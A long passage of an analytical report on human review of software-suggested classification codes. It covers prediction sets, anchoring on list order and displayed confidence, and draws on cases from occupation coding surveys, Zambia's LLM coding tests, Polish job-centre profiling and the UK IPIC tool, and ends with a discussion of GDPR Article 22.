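The measured accuracy doesn't depend on the explanation, so the finding holds for this task, but the inequality shows why it may not hold for coding. Suppose the restriction raises $s$ by two points, and officers who are free to leave the list find the right code in 30% of the cases where it is missing. With 98% coverage, the restriction gains 1.96 points and loses 0.6, but with 75% coverage it gains 1.5 points and loses 7.5.

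Restricting officers to the list makes some cases worse even when average accuracy rises. Straitouri and colleagues define counterfactual harm as the share of cases in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Suppose officers working alone code 700 of 1,000 cases correctly. A compulsory list contains the right code in 900 cases, and officers choose it in 85% of them, so 765 cases end up right. In the other 100 cases, officers working alone would have got 40 right. The list therefore adds 105 correct codes among the 900 cases and loses 40 among the other 100. The net gain is 65, but 40 importers or patients have a wrong code that they would not have had without the list.

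This calculation assumes that an officer who would choose the right code without a list would also choose it from a shorter list that includes it. Under that assumption, an office can estimate the harm before installing the software. It runs the software on cases that officers coded by hand and that have independent reference codes, then counts those in which the officer was right but the list lacked the right code.

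Anchoring can violate the assumption. An officer working alone might correctly code "keeps the accounts for a small firm" as bookkeeper (3433), but choose accounting clerk (4121) from a list that includes both codes and puts accounting clerk first. The count would not include this case. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the count is a lower limit on the harm under a weaker assumption, which concerns only average success rates.

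In data from two image-labelling studies, every compulsory list that left out any labels caused some harm, and capping the harm at 1% of cases ruled out the lists that gave the highest accuracy. This measure of harm treats all errors as equally bad. A customs office would have to weight the harmed cases by their consequences, since a missed import licence matters more than a mix-up between two codes with the same duty.

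*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes another way to combine people and prediction sets. The person first proposes a set of possible answers, and the software then revises it. The method limits how often the software removes a right answer the person included, and it aims to add right answers the person missed. In the bookkeeping case, an officer could enter both 3433 and 4121 before seeing any suggestions. This is less work than making a full decision first, and it would record which codes the officer had in mind. The officer would still have to choose one code from the final set.

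*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) proposes selecting several people for each case and combining their answers, typically by majority vote. Voting helps if people make different mistakes, but it can't correct an error they all make because they saw the same list.

Neither design includes guidance for officers on how to use the set that appears on the screen. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the best use of a prediction set as underdefined. Coverage gives no probability for any code within a particular set. If a set contains two codes, they could be equally likely, or one could be three times as likely as the other, and these cases call for different amounts of checking.

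### How order affects the choice

Officers usually choose the first code more often than any other. Since the first code is the most likely to be right, even officers who ignored its position would choose it often, so this pattern alone is not evidence of anchoring.

Randomizing the order separates the two explanations. Suppose researchers show many officers the bookkeeping case, randomly choosing for each officer whether 4121 or 3433 comes first, and 62% choose 4121 when it is first but 44% when it is second. The description and codes are the same for both groups, so the 18-point difference estimates the effect of position. To detect a difference of this size reliably, the researchers would need about 120 independent decisions in each order. They should also hide the probabilities or test them separately, because a list with 45% above 48% would reveal that the order had been changed.

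Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007, *In Google We Trust*) tracked students' eyes while they used Google, and changed the order of the results for some of them. The students favoured links near the top even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant. When the researchers made the ranking worse, the students looked more carefully but still succeeded less often. The size of the effect may differ for officers, because a search user can try another link, whereas an officer usually enters one code and moves on.

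A pull toward the first code can improve accuracy when that code is much more likely to be right than the second. Suppose the first code is right in 70% of cases and the second in 15%, and that position raises the chance of choosing a code by nine percentage points when it is first and lowers it by nine when it is second. Compared with random order, ranking by probability then adds 0.09 × 0.70 − 0.09 × 0.15, or about five points, to accuracy. When the two codes have probabilities of 48% and 45%, the same pull adds only about 0.3 points. But it still moves nine of every hundred such answers to the first code, which distorts the statistics because the shift is always in the same direction. An office could reasonably keep the ranking for most cases and randomise the order only when the leading codes are nearly tied.

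### Occupation coding during interviews

*Occupation Coding During the Interview* (Schierholz, Gensicke and Tschersich, 2016) reports the closest large test of choosing from suggested codes. The test was part of a 2014 German telephone survey that collected job descriptions from 1,064 people. Respondents chose their own occupations from options the interviewer read out, so no professional coder or official made the choice. The interviewer first typed in the respondent's answer to an open question about the job and asked some further questions. The software then proposed up to five job titles, each linked to one of the 1,286 categories in the German classification, followed by the option "other occupation".

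Of the 1,064 respondents, 72.4% chose a suggested title and 13.6% chose "other occupation". For another 10.0%, the software found nothing to suggest. LMU Munich's *New Methods for Job and Occupation Classification* reports that in later telephone and face-to-face tests, 55% to 85% of answers could be coded this way.

The software picked the most probable titles but listed them in the order of their classification codes, so the most probable title could appear anywhere on the list. Position was therefore much less tied to probability than usual. The researchers could have compared titles with similar estimated probabilities in different positions, although classification order is not random and puts related jobs next to each other. They instead evaluated the share of answers coded, interview time and the quality of the codes.

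They also listened to recordings of 209 interviews and found that interviewers often changed the list. In 46% of the interviews, the interviewer left out at least one suggested title, usually because it was clearly wrong or because another title matched the respondent's own words. In 13%, the interviewer mentioned only one title, and in another 4% the interviewer read out none and chose the code. Interviewers read out "other occupation" in only 18%. Respondents who didn't hear this option could still object to the suggestions, but they had to think of doing so. This may partly explain why few respondents chose the option, though it also came last and applied to fewer people.

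The suggested titles did not include the category one professional coder chose for 36.0% of the respondents eligible to choose. Only about 16% of the people who answered the question chose "other occupation", so at least a fifth accepted a title although the coder's category was not on offer. Not all of them were wrong. For example, a "vice director and teacher" chose "Teacher – Elementary School", which captured a detail the interviewer had not typed in, while both professional coders put him in a category for school managers.

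Others chose a title that was true but too general. A man who sold trucks accepted "salesman" because the software had not suggested "motor vehicle seller". The title belonged to a category for general retail sales, so his code was wrong. A vague option can attract people who would reject a specific wrong one, and "Other articles of plastics" (39.26) might similarly attract an officer classifying the phone film. Schierholz and colleagues suggest rewording or removing such titles. They expect this to improve quality but leave fewer answers coded during the interview.

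Overall, the respondents' choices were about as good as professional coding. They agreed with the two professional coders in 62% and 66% of cases, and the coders agreed with each other in 66% of the same cases. Two student assistants then reviewed the 368 cases in which at least one coder differed from the respondent. Both assistants judged the respondent's code wrong in 23 cases, one coder's code wrong in 21 and the other's wrong in 42. Respondents know their own jobs, which gives them an advantage over an officer who has only the written description.

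Choosing a title took an average of 37 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the open question about job duties that it could replace. The average saving was less than 7 seconds, though, because the 15.8% of people who chose "other occupation" still had to answer the open question. If they also spent 37 seconds on the list, the average for everyone who saw suggestions would be 37 + 0.158 × 44, or about 44 seconds, so the list would save time only if it replaced more than one question. The researchers recommend offering the list only when the software can match the description well. In their data, this would have cut the share choosing "other occupation" to 8.4% and the average time to about 41 seconds.

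In a small experiment in the appendix to *Occupation Coding During the Interview* (2016), researchers tried to make the list easier to reject by giving some respondents an extra option, "similar occupation", which led to further questions just as "other occupation" did. Only 7.9% of these respondents chose either option, compared with 16.6% of those who had only "other occupation". The researchers doubt that the effect is real. The 7.9% is only six people, and their codes agreed with a professional coder's slightly more often than the codes in the main group.

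The interviewers also noted whether respondents hesitated. Codes chosen after a short hesitation agreed with at least one professional coder in 65.1% of cases, compared with 75.5% when nothing unusual happened. But most of the codes that neither coder supported came from respondents who didn't hesitate, so asking again only when someone hesitated would have missed most of them.

### What a displayed probability does

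In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether a person's income was above a certain level from a few facts about them. The software that advised the participants was about as accurate as they were. When it displayed its confidence, participants relied on it more when it was more likely to be right, but their final accuracy did not improve. The researchers concluded that people also need knowledge that the software lacks, so that they can correct its errors.

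A simple example shows how trust can improve without accuracy. Take a group of low-confidence cases in which the software's first code is right half the time. Officers who can't see the confidence accept 80% of these codes, and officers who can see it accept 40%. The second group's trust fits the software better. But if officers' own codes are also right only half the time on such cases, because the descriptions are vague, final accuracy is 50% for both groups. If officers could ring the respondent and so reach 80% on the codes they reject, accuracy would be 56% without the displayed confidence and 68% with it. (Both calculations assume that officers can't tell which of the low-confidence codes are wrong.)

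In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) modelled how people use advice, then adjusted the software's displayed confidence to improve their final answers. Across four tasks, people did better when the displayed confidence was exaggerated. This makes sense if people give too little weight to advice that is usually better than their own judgement. It would be risky in an office, because the exaggeration also makes people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

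Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, found that miscalibrated confidence led people to rely on the software at the wrong times and made their decisions worse. Participants had difficulty noticing the miscalibration. When told about it, they trusted the software less, but then rejected too much good advice, and their decisions did not improve. This is compatible with the finding of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who chose their distortion to suit the people who would see it, whereas ordinary miscalibration has no such purpose. The study by Li, Yang and colleagues is therefore the better guide for an office. It suggests that a note saying "scores may be inaccurate" is a poor substitute for correcting the scores.

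None of these experiments compares displayed probabilities with verbal labels or with a warning that appears only on uncertain cases. The image-labelling experiment with four displays can't isolate the effect of showing probabilities, because both displays that showed them also differed in length from the prediction set.

A label such as "medium confidence" would be quicker to read than a percentage, but it usually describes only the first code. A first code at 48% would get the same label whether the second was at 45% or 5%. A warning could instead be based on the gap between the two best codes, as in NCI's advice on expert review. It would appear less often than the ineffective "Verify" notice in the flight experiment. It is not known whether officers would respond to a rarer warning, but an office could test this by showing it on a random half of the close cases.

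### The same list with different numbers

Suppose an officer is coding the respondent who "keeps the accounts for a small firm", and the screen shows one of these two displays:

| Code | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and bookkeeping clerk (4121) | 48% | 90% |
| Bookkeeper (3433) | 45% | 8% |
| Accountant (2411) | 7% | 2% |

If the probabilities are calibrated, an officer who accepts the first code will be wrong in 52% of cases like Display A and 10% of cases like Display B. In Display A, the order of the first two codes means almost nothing. The officer needs a fact that distinguishes them, such as the job's skill level, and should look for it in the rest of the questionnaire or ask the respondent.

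As in the earlier example, an error costs 50 units. Suppose a call to the respondent costs 10 units and always settles whether the job is 4121 or 3433. In Display A, the call raises the chance of a right code from 48% to 93%, which saves 22.5 units on average (0.45 × 50). In Display B, it raises the chance from 90% to 98%, which saves 4 units on average. The officer should therefore call only in Display A, where the saving exceeds the cost of the call.

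If a call is impossible, the officer can't use a broader category instead, because 4121 and 3433 start with different digits. A system that accepts more than one code, as SOCAssign does, would let the officer record both. Otherwise, the officer has to choose one and should mark the case as uncertain.

The officer still needs to read the file when the software shows Display B. Suppose the file mentions a bookkeeping qualification that the software did not take into account, and that such qualifications are five times as common among bookkeepers as among clerks. If we ignore the accountant's code, the odds of clerk to bookkeeper in Display A change from 48:45 to 48:225, which gives the bookkeeper's code a probability of 82%. In Display B, they change from 90:8 to 90:40, and the clerk's code is still the better choice at 69%. To reverse the order in Display B, a fact would have to be more than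 about eleven times as common among bookkeepers as among clerks. The officer should follow strong contrary evidence in either case, but needs less of it to reject the clerk's code in Display A.

The experiments suggest that people respond to such numbers in roughly the right direction, so they would probably accept the first code more often in Display B than in Display A. We know less about whether they would look for the missing fact in Display A, because participants in the image and text experiments had nothing else to look up and nobody to ask. The French coders using OPERAS checked every suggestion whatever its score, but they knew they were in a trial.

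The greater danger is software that shows Display B when Display A would be accurate. The officer would then accept a code that is wrong more than half the time and skip a call that appears to be worth 4 units but is worth 22.5. Nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that officers would not easily discover it through experience.

A prediction set would give the officer some of the same information without numbers. With the 22% cut-off from the earlier example, the officer would see two codes in the first case and one in the second. Two codes in random order, without percentages, would at least show that there is still a choice to make. A single code gives the officer nothing to compare it with, so if the software is overconfident, the bookkeeper's code will be missing in the cases where the officer most needs to see it.

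## What records from systems in use show

The coders in the trials knew researchers were studying them, while government inventories, regulators' decisions and fieldwork describe people using software in their ordinary work, often over many thousands of cases. But usually nobody has established the right answer for each case, so these records are a better guide to how offices use suggestions than to whether the final decisions are right.

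### Suggested and automatic codes in national statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses suggested codes in one survey and mostly automatic codes in another. For its survey of occupational employment and wages, states send in files of job titles, sometimes with short descriptions. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, an autocoder reads each title and recommends up to two six-digit occupation codes, with a probability for each. The bureau adds the codes with probabilities above a certain threshold to the file and returns it to the state, whose coders use them to help choose the final code.

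This threshold determines whether the coder sees a suggestion, unlike an auto-coding threshold. Suppose 70% of the software's first codes are above the threshold and 90% of those are right, compared with 50% of the rest. If the bureau showed every first code, coders would see a wrong one in 22% of cases. With the threshold, they see a wrong one in 7% of all cases, and they code the hardest 30% without a suggestion that could anchor them. The disadvantage is that coders who see mostly good suggestions may check them less.

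The bureau's survey of workplace injuries and illnesses has automated much more of its coding. It collects hundreds of thousands of written accounts a year, and each case needs codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source and sometimes a secondary source. The bureau began using an autocoder for review in 2012 and gradually let it assign codes. For 2022, the software assigned 92% of the codes, which staff then validated.

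The 92% is a share of individual codes, so the share of cases that the software coded completely could be quite different. If every case has six elements and the remaining 8% of codes were all the codes in 8% of cases, the software would have finished 92% of cases. If no case was missing more than one code, a person would have had to supply a code in 48% of cases.

The order of work also seems to have reversed. When the bureau used the autocoder only for review, people presumably coded each case first, and a disagreement with the software gave them a reason to look again. Staff who validate an automatic code start from the software's answer. Like the decide-first experiments, the earlier arrangement also produced codes that people had chosen before seeing the software's, which are useful for evaluation.

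"Validated" could mean that someone read every case or that someone checked a sample. A full check is feasible, since 200,000 cases a year would produce about a million automatic codes, and spending ten seconds on each would take roughly 2,800 hours. In ten seconds a reviewer could notice that a code is absurd, but probably not that a neighbouring code fits better.

The bureau retrains the software every year on millions of past cases. If these include cases that the software coded and staff left unchanged, any error that staff missed becomes a training example for the next version.

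The Australian Bureau of Statistics offers occupation coding to other organisations. An agency sends job descriptions from a form or survey, and the software returns codes from the national classification. It recognises informal titles and codes "brickie", for example, as Bricklayer (371131). The Australian Public Service Commission's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service* reports that 6 government agencies and 8 other organisations were using the service by September 2025, three months after its public beta release. The bureau also planned to use it for the 2026 Census.

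One user, the Queensland Government Statistician's Office, was impressed that the service coded 100,000 records in five minutes, work that takes its staff weeks. At more than 300 records a second, no one can check each code as the software assigns it, so any human review has to come afterwards.

Users reported higher rates of automatic coding and less clerical effort, which implies that people still code some descriptions. The Commission does not report what share these make up or explain what agencies do with them, but they could account for most of the remaining work. If the service left 10% of the 100,000 records uncoded and a clerk needed one minute for each, coding them would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. One minute may be too little, because the uncoded descriptions would tend to be the vaguest.

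In a census, a wrong code slightly changes a total. The service can also code answers in administrative forms as people submit them, and if an agency uses the code to decide what to offer someone, an error affects that person directly.

### When the model scores higher than the person

In Zambia's Labour Force Survey, interviewers visit households and write down each worker's job title, a description of the job and the employer's main activity. They then choose a four-digit occupation code and a four-digit industry code. The two codebooks are 433 and 306 pages long, and a badly misspelled search term can prevent an interviewer from finding the right entry.

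Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*, tested language models on 1,000 responses from the 2023 survey. The software retrieved the twenty codes closest in meaning to the written notes, added the closest "not elsewhere classified" code if it was missing, and had a model choose one from the list. Officials at the Zambia Statistics Agency supplied the reference codes. The team hoped to put the system into full use by the end of 2025.

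Enumerators matched the reference occupation code in 50.7% of cases, and the best model, GPT-4.1, matched it in 62.5%. For industry codes, the best model matched the reference in 65.5% of cases, about 17 percentage points more than the enumerators. The cheapest model, GPT-5 Nano, had a match rate at least 10 points higher than the enumerators' on both classifications and cost $1.07 per thousand responses.

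The enumerators' 50.7% is close to the rate at which separate coding centres agreed with each other in the data behind the OPERAG test, so it does not suggest that the enumerators were unusually careless. The comparison also favours the models in two ways.

First, the models' instructions included some of the experts' conventions, in eleven worked examples that the researchers had chosen to illustrate common errors. Each example explained its reference code. For example, a Zambian soldier counts as a commissioned officer unless the notes state otherwise, and someone selling chicken is assumed to work on the street rather than in a shop or restaurant. The gap might have been smaller if enumerators had received the same explanations.

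Second, enumerators heard the whole conversation, while the models had only the notes. Suppose a woman says she runs a butcher's shop, and the enumerator writes "selling meat" but chooses the code for a specialised shop. An official who later reads the note may choose the code for a general store, and so may the model. The test would then count the enumerator's code as an error, although only the enumerator knew what kind of shop it was.

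Even if the reference codes are accepted as right, a higher average score doesn't mean that people add nothing. The published figures make it possible to estimate how often only the enumerator was right. If $p_b$ is the share of cases that only the model got right, $p_c$ the share that only the enumerator got right, and $\Delta = p_b - p_c$, the standard error of the difference over $n$ cases is

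$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{(p_b+p_c)-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

For GPT-4.1 on occupations, $\Delta$ is 0.118 and the standard error is 0.0170, so $p_b + p_c$ is about 0.303. The 1,000 cases therefore divide roughly as follows:

| Who matched the reference occupation code | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 415 |
| Only the model | 210 |
| Only the enumerator | 92 |
| Neither | 283 |

If enumerators could always tell whether their own code or the model's was right, accuracy would reach 71.7%, about nine points above the model's 62.5% alone. To improve on the model at all, they would have to be good at recognising when their own code was better, because when only one of the two codes was right, it was the model's in 70% of cases. Enumerators who always kept their own code would lower accuracy to 50.7%.

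In the decide-first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants kept 84% of their right answers and 41% of their wrong ones when the AI system contradicted them. At those rates, enumerators would keep 77 of their 92 right codes, but also 86 wrong ones that the model could have corrected. Their final accuracy would be 61.6%, slightly below that of the model alone. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a person can improve greatly with the software's help and still add nothing to its accuracy.

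The enumerator's notes matter more than the enumerator's choice of code. The models depend entirely on these notes, but enumerators often write almost the same words in all three fields. Rossow and colleagues attribute most of the models' remaining errors to incomplete descriptions and faulty reference codes, and doubt that more capable models would score much higher on the same data. They recommend that enumerators spend less time on codes and more on notes, recording details such as whether a farmer grows food mainly for sale or whether a trader works in a shop or at a market stall.

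Agency officials estimate that enumerators take up to ten minutes to classify a response. Rossow and colleagues calculate that automatic coding would save enumerators 130 working days a year over 10,400 responses, assuming only three minutes per code.

Local knowledge is another reason to keep people involved. In early tests, the models tended to code a chicken seller as a fast-food worker. Most also failed to code a brewer of kachasu correctly, because the right code depends on kachasu being a distilled drink that is illegal in Zambia and so not sold in ordinary shops. The researchers could add instructions about these cases because someone familiar with Zambia had noticed the errors.

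### Why Polish counsellors rarely changed a profile

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The software gave each person one profile, with no list of alternatives, so the counsellor could only keep the result or change it. The choice mattered because about a third of people received the third profile, which barred them from most forms of support.

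The profile depended on 24 items of information. Eight, such as age, education and time out of work, came from the job centre's records. The counsellor asked about the rest in an interview and chose each answer from a fixed list. The software then added up scores for the answers.

Counsellors changed the computed profile in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 document by Poland's labour ministry, cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a consistent figure of just under 1 in 100. The ministry document also reports that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Both percentages can be true because each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is about 1.4 changes.

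Counsellors probably objected to more than the 1 profile in 170 that they changed. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres described profiling as useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. This evidence is indirect, because an office can dislike a system and still agree with most of its results.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give a more practical explanation. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, while keeping the computed profile required none. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

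Counsellors had very little time. According to ministry statistics, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. If a justification took three minutes to write, changing a profile would have lengthened the average interview by more than half.

Counsellors could also influence the result by deciding how to phrase the questions and which listed answer to select, which the 0.58% does not include. The unemployed person saw neither the list nor the selection. The 22 possible answers to one question about obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor chose "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-search skills and self-presentation" if it was personal hygiene.

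Other answers depended on conditions. A client might be willing to commute three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as willingness to commute. Each of these choices by the counsellor could affect the score, but the software recorded it as the client's answer.

Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* describes three ways staff used the tool. Many treated the computer as the decision-maker, others used its result as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. Counsellors could make this adjustment without a recorded change by selecting answers that led to the desired profile. Unemployed people also tried to influence their own scores. In either case, the log would show that the counsellor had accepted the software's result, although the counsellor or the unemployed person had chosen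 it in advance.

The same thing can happen with a shortlist. If an officer rewrites "keeps the accounts for a small firm" as "bookkeeper" and the software then ranks code 3433 first, the log will show an accepted first suggestion. An office that keeps only the final description can't tell whether the officer rewrote it or accepted the software's original first suggestion. Saving each version of the description would show which happened.

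The Polish figure limits how many errors the recorded changes could have corrected. If the software gave 10% of people the wrong profile, and every change a counsellor made was right, the changes corrected at most 5.8% of the wrong profiles (0.58 out of every 10). They could have corrected more than half of the errors only if the software was wrong in fewer than 1.2% of cases. The true error rate is unknown and hard to define because there is no independent test of which profile a person should have had.

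The people being profiled also had little chance to correct errors. Some did not know that the counsellor was profiling them, and they had no right to appeal the result. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified the data in law, and the government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

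### Giving reasons only for rejection

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases staff should work on next and what action they should consider. It applies fixed rules rather than a model trained on past decisions. It lists its recommendations in order of priority, and staff accept or reject each one. Because the tool ranks cases, staff do not choose between several answers for the same person.

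The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials and other documents about IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

The immigration-law website EIN, drawing on the Guardian's coverage of the same documents, adds that officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons. The two accounts agree but are not independent, since both rest on the material disclosed to Privacy International. Lawyers for migrants offer some separate evidence from their clients' cases, reporting in a statement published by Privacy International that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The rule that officials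 must explain only rejections therefore seems well supported, although the exact wording on their screens would be better evidence than descriptions of it.

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It added that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, which staff must still enter in the main casework system. The department also checks random samples of its data and rules every year.

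All of this is compatible with the one-sided rule. Officials with no target for acceptances still save time by accepting. Encouraging them to reject suggestions is a general instruction, and in the experiments general instructions did little to stop people following wrong advice. The separate casework step is a stronger safeguard because it gives officials a second chance to notice a mistake. How much it helps depends on whether they reconsider the case then or just copy the accepted action into another system.

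The yearly checks could find errors that individual officials missed. But if the samples include only cases that IPIC recommended, the checks can't find people whom the rules wrongly left out.

The ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents. It accepted the department's description of IPIC but did not test how carefully staff review recommendations. Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International later filed a complaint with the ICO, arguing that IPIC and another Home Office tool breach privacy law.

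The effect of a one-sided rule depends on how much an officer cares about the error compared with the effort of writing a reason. Suppose an officer thinks that the suggested code has probability $p_1$ of being right and another code has probability $p_2$. If the officer gives an error a weight of $w$ and the written reason costs $j$, rejecting the suggestion is worthwhile for the officer when

$$(p_2 - p_1)\,w > j.$$

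In the bookkeeping case, the officer reads the file and thinks the suggested clerk's code (4121) has a 35% chance of being right and the bookkeeper's code (3433) has a 60% chance. Suppose the effort of writing a reason counts as 2 units. If the officer weights an error at 50 units, as the office does, the expected benefit of rejecting the suggestion is 12.5 units, so the officer will write the reason. An officer under pressure to finish may weight an error at only 5 units, because someone else will bear most of the consequences. The expected benefit is then 1.25 units, which is less than the effort of writing a reason, so the officer accepts a code they think is probably wrong.

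A conscientious officer with enough time would therefore reject almost as often under a one-sided rule as without it. The rule does the most harm where officers are rushed, rarely learn about their mistakes and fear questions about rejections. All three conditions seem to have applied in Polish job centres.

There are also good arguments for the rule. Developers can learn from written reasons for rejections where the software fails, and having to give reasons makes it harder for officials to reject its results out of carelessness or prejudice. Poland's government introduced profiling partly because it considered counsellors' earlier decisions arbitrary. If the software is usually right when it disagrees with staff, as the model was in Zambia, a requirement that discourages weak objections could also improve accuracy. By the formula above, officials are more likely to go ahead with strong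 objections than with weak ones.

If officers must give reasons only when they disagree with the software, supervisors cannot examine the reasoning behind results that officers may have accepted without checking. Under such a rule, counsellors would have written justifications for about 58 of every 10,000 Polish profiles. Requiring a reason for every acceptance as well would take a lot of time and would probably produce many copied phrases.

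An office could instead ask for reasons in a random 2% of acceptances, which would add about 199 explanations to the 58. The software would have to select these cases after the officer's decision, since otherwise officers could check only the selected cases carefully. Some officers would still invent a reason afterwards, but others would find that they couldn't give one.

### Records without a known right answer

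Even without reference codes, timestamps can show that an officer did not check a case. Someone who accepts a tariff code two seconds after it appears has not read the chapter notes. A longer time does not show that the officer did check, because a case may stay open for three minutes while the officer answers the phone. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska similarly infer from the short length of the Polish interviews that counsellors probably did not ask some of the questions directly.

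A change in the rules can also be informative. Suppose an office stops requiring a reason for rejections, and the share of rejected suggestions rises from 0.6% to 3% while the software and the mix of cases stay the same. The earlier rate then understated how often officers disagreed with the software. To find out whether the extra rejections were right, the office would still need independent codes for those cases. (How to interpret such rates is a matter for the section on testing officers.)

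Comparing totals can reveal large differences between human and software coding. Rossow and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini code the jobs of 7,701 workers from Zambia's 2022 survey and compared the results with the enumerators' codes. They did not compare this larger group's codes with expert codes.

| Occupation group | Enumerators | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Services and sales workers | 27.7% | 32.8% |
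| Plant and machine operators | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Managers | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Armed forces | 1.6% | 0.03% |

The researchers treat the model's totals as the better estimates because the models scored higher on the 1,000 test cases. They also found a smaller share of manufacturing jobs, 7.7% compared with 9.4%, and suggest that Zambia may be moving towards services faster than its statistics show. This is possible, but a higher score on individual cases does not guarantee better totals, because the model's remaining errors may all go in one direction.

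A review can start with the largest disagreements. Enumerators classed 595 people as managers whom the model placed in other groups, while the model classed only 51 people as managers whom enumerators placed in other groups. Enumerators may have counted market traders as managers because the traders ran their own businesses, or the model may have missed managers whose notes were too short.

Enumerators gave 126 people a military code when the model did not, and the model gave only one person a military code when the enumerator did not. If the model had the same worked example about soldiers as in the main test, it should have recognised descriptions of military work, so mistakes in the enumerators' codes are a plausible explanation. An official at the agency's headquarters takes about a minute per code and could check all 127 descriptions in just over two hours.

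Such a check would still miss cases in which the enumerator and the model chose the same wrong code. In the test with reference codes, neither the enumerator's code nor the model's matched the experts' in about 283 of 1,000 cases, and comparing only their answers would not have flagged those in which the two agreed.

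## What the law counts as a human decision

European and British data protection law treats decisions made by software differently from those made by people, and an officer's click does not by itself show that a person made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A code can have such effects, for example when it determines what support an unemployed person receives. Whether Article 22 applies then depends on whether there was meaningful human involvement, which means that someone with authority and competence weighed the case.

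### Authority, competence and attention

Under European data protection guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply the software's output without really influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The review has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

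A coding office can fail on any of these points. Officers lack authority if the screen accepts only the listed codes, or if a supervisor has to approve every change. They lack competence if they don't know the classification well enough to find a code the software left out. An officer with both has still not considered the data if they accept the first code after two seconds.

In the guidelines' example, a decision is no longer solely automated when a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account. In occupational coding, the file may contain only a four-word job description, which leaves no other factors to consider. It seems reasonable to count the decision as human if the officer reads the description and compares the definitions of the likely codes, since the officer has then considered all the available information.

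High agreement with the software does not by itself show a breach. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes an early view of the UK regulator, the ICO, that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Officers who agree with good software 97% of the time may be doing their job well, but the office needs some evidence that they are. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, and the Polish counsellors lacked that confidence.

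### When the suggestion is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether consumers will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

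The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in case C-634/21. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was poor.

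The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally couldn't explain it. Treating the score as merely preparatory would make Article 22 easy to get around.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score might not count as a decision if banks often lent to people who scored badly. For suggested codes, the equivalent fact is how officers respond when the software suggests a code with bad consequences for someone.

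An overall acceptance rate can hide how often officers accept suggestions to limit support. Suppose software sorts 1,000 jobseekers and suggests "limited support" for 100 of them. Officers accept 95 of those suggestions but change 360 of the other 900. The overall acceptance rate is 63.5%, which looks like independent judgement. But for people the software would deny full support, the rate is 95%, which is close to the pattern in SCHUFA.

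Even a 95% acceptance rate doesn't show how much the software influenced officers. Suppose they accept the suggested category for 95 of 100 people. If officers who had not seen the suggestions would have put 93 of the same people in that category, the software changed little. If they would have put only 60 there, it moved at least 35 people. The judgment's phrases "draws strongly" and "determining role" suggest that influence is what matters, but the Court inferred influence from how often refusals followed poor scores. A court might also infer it from an acceptance rate unless the office could show what its officers decide without suggestions.

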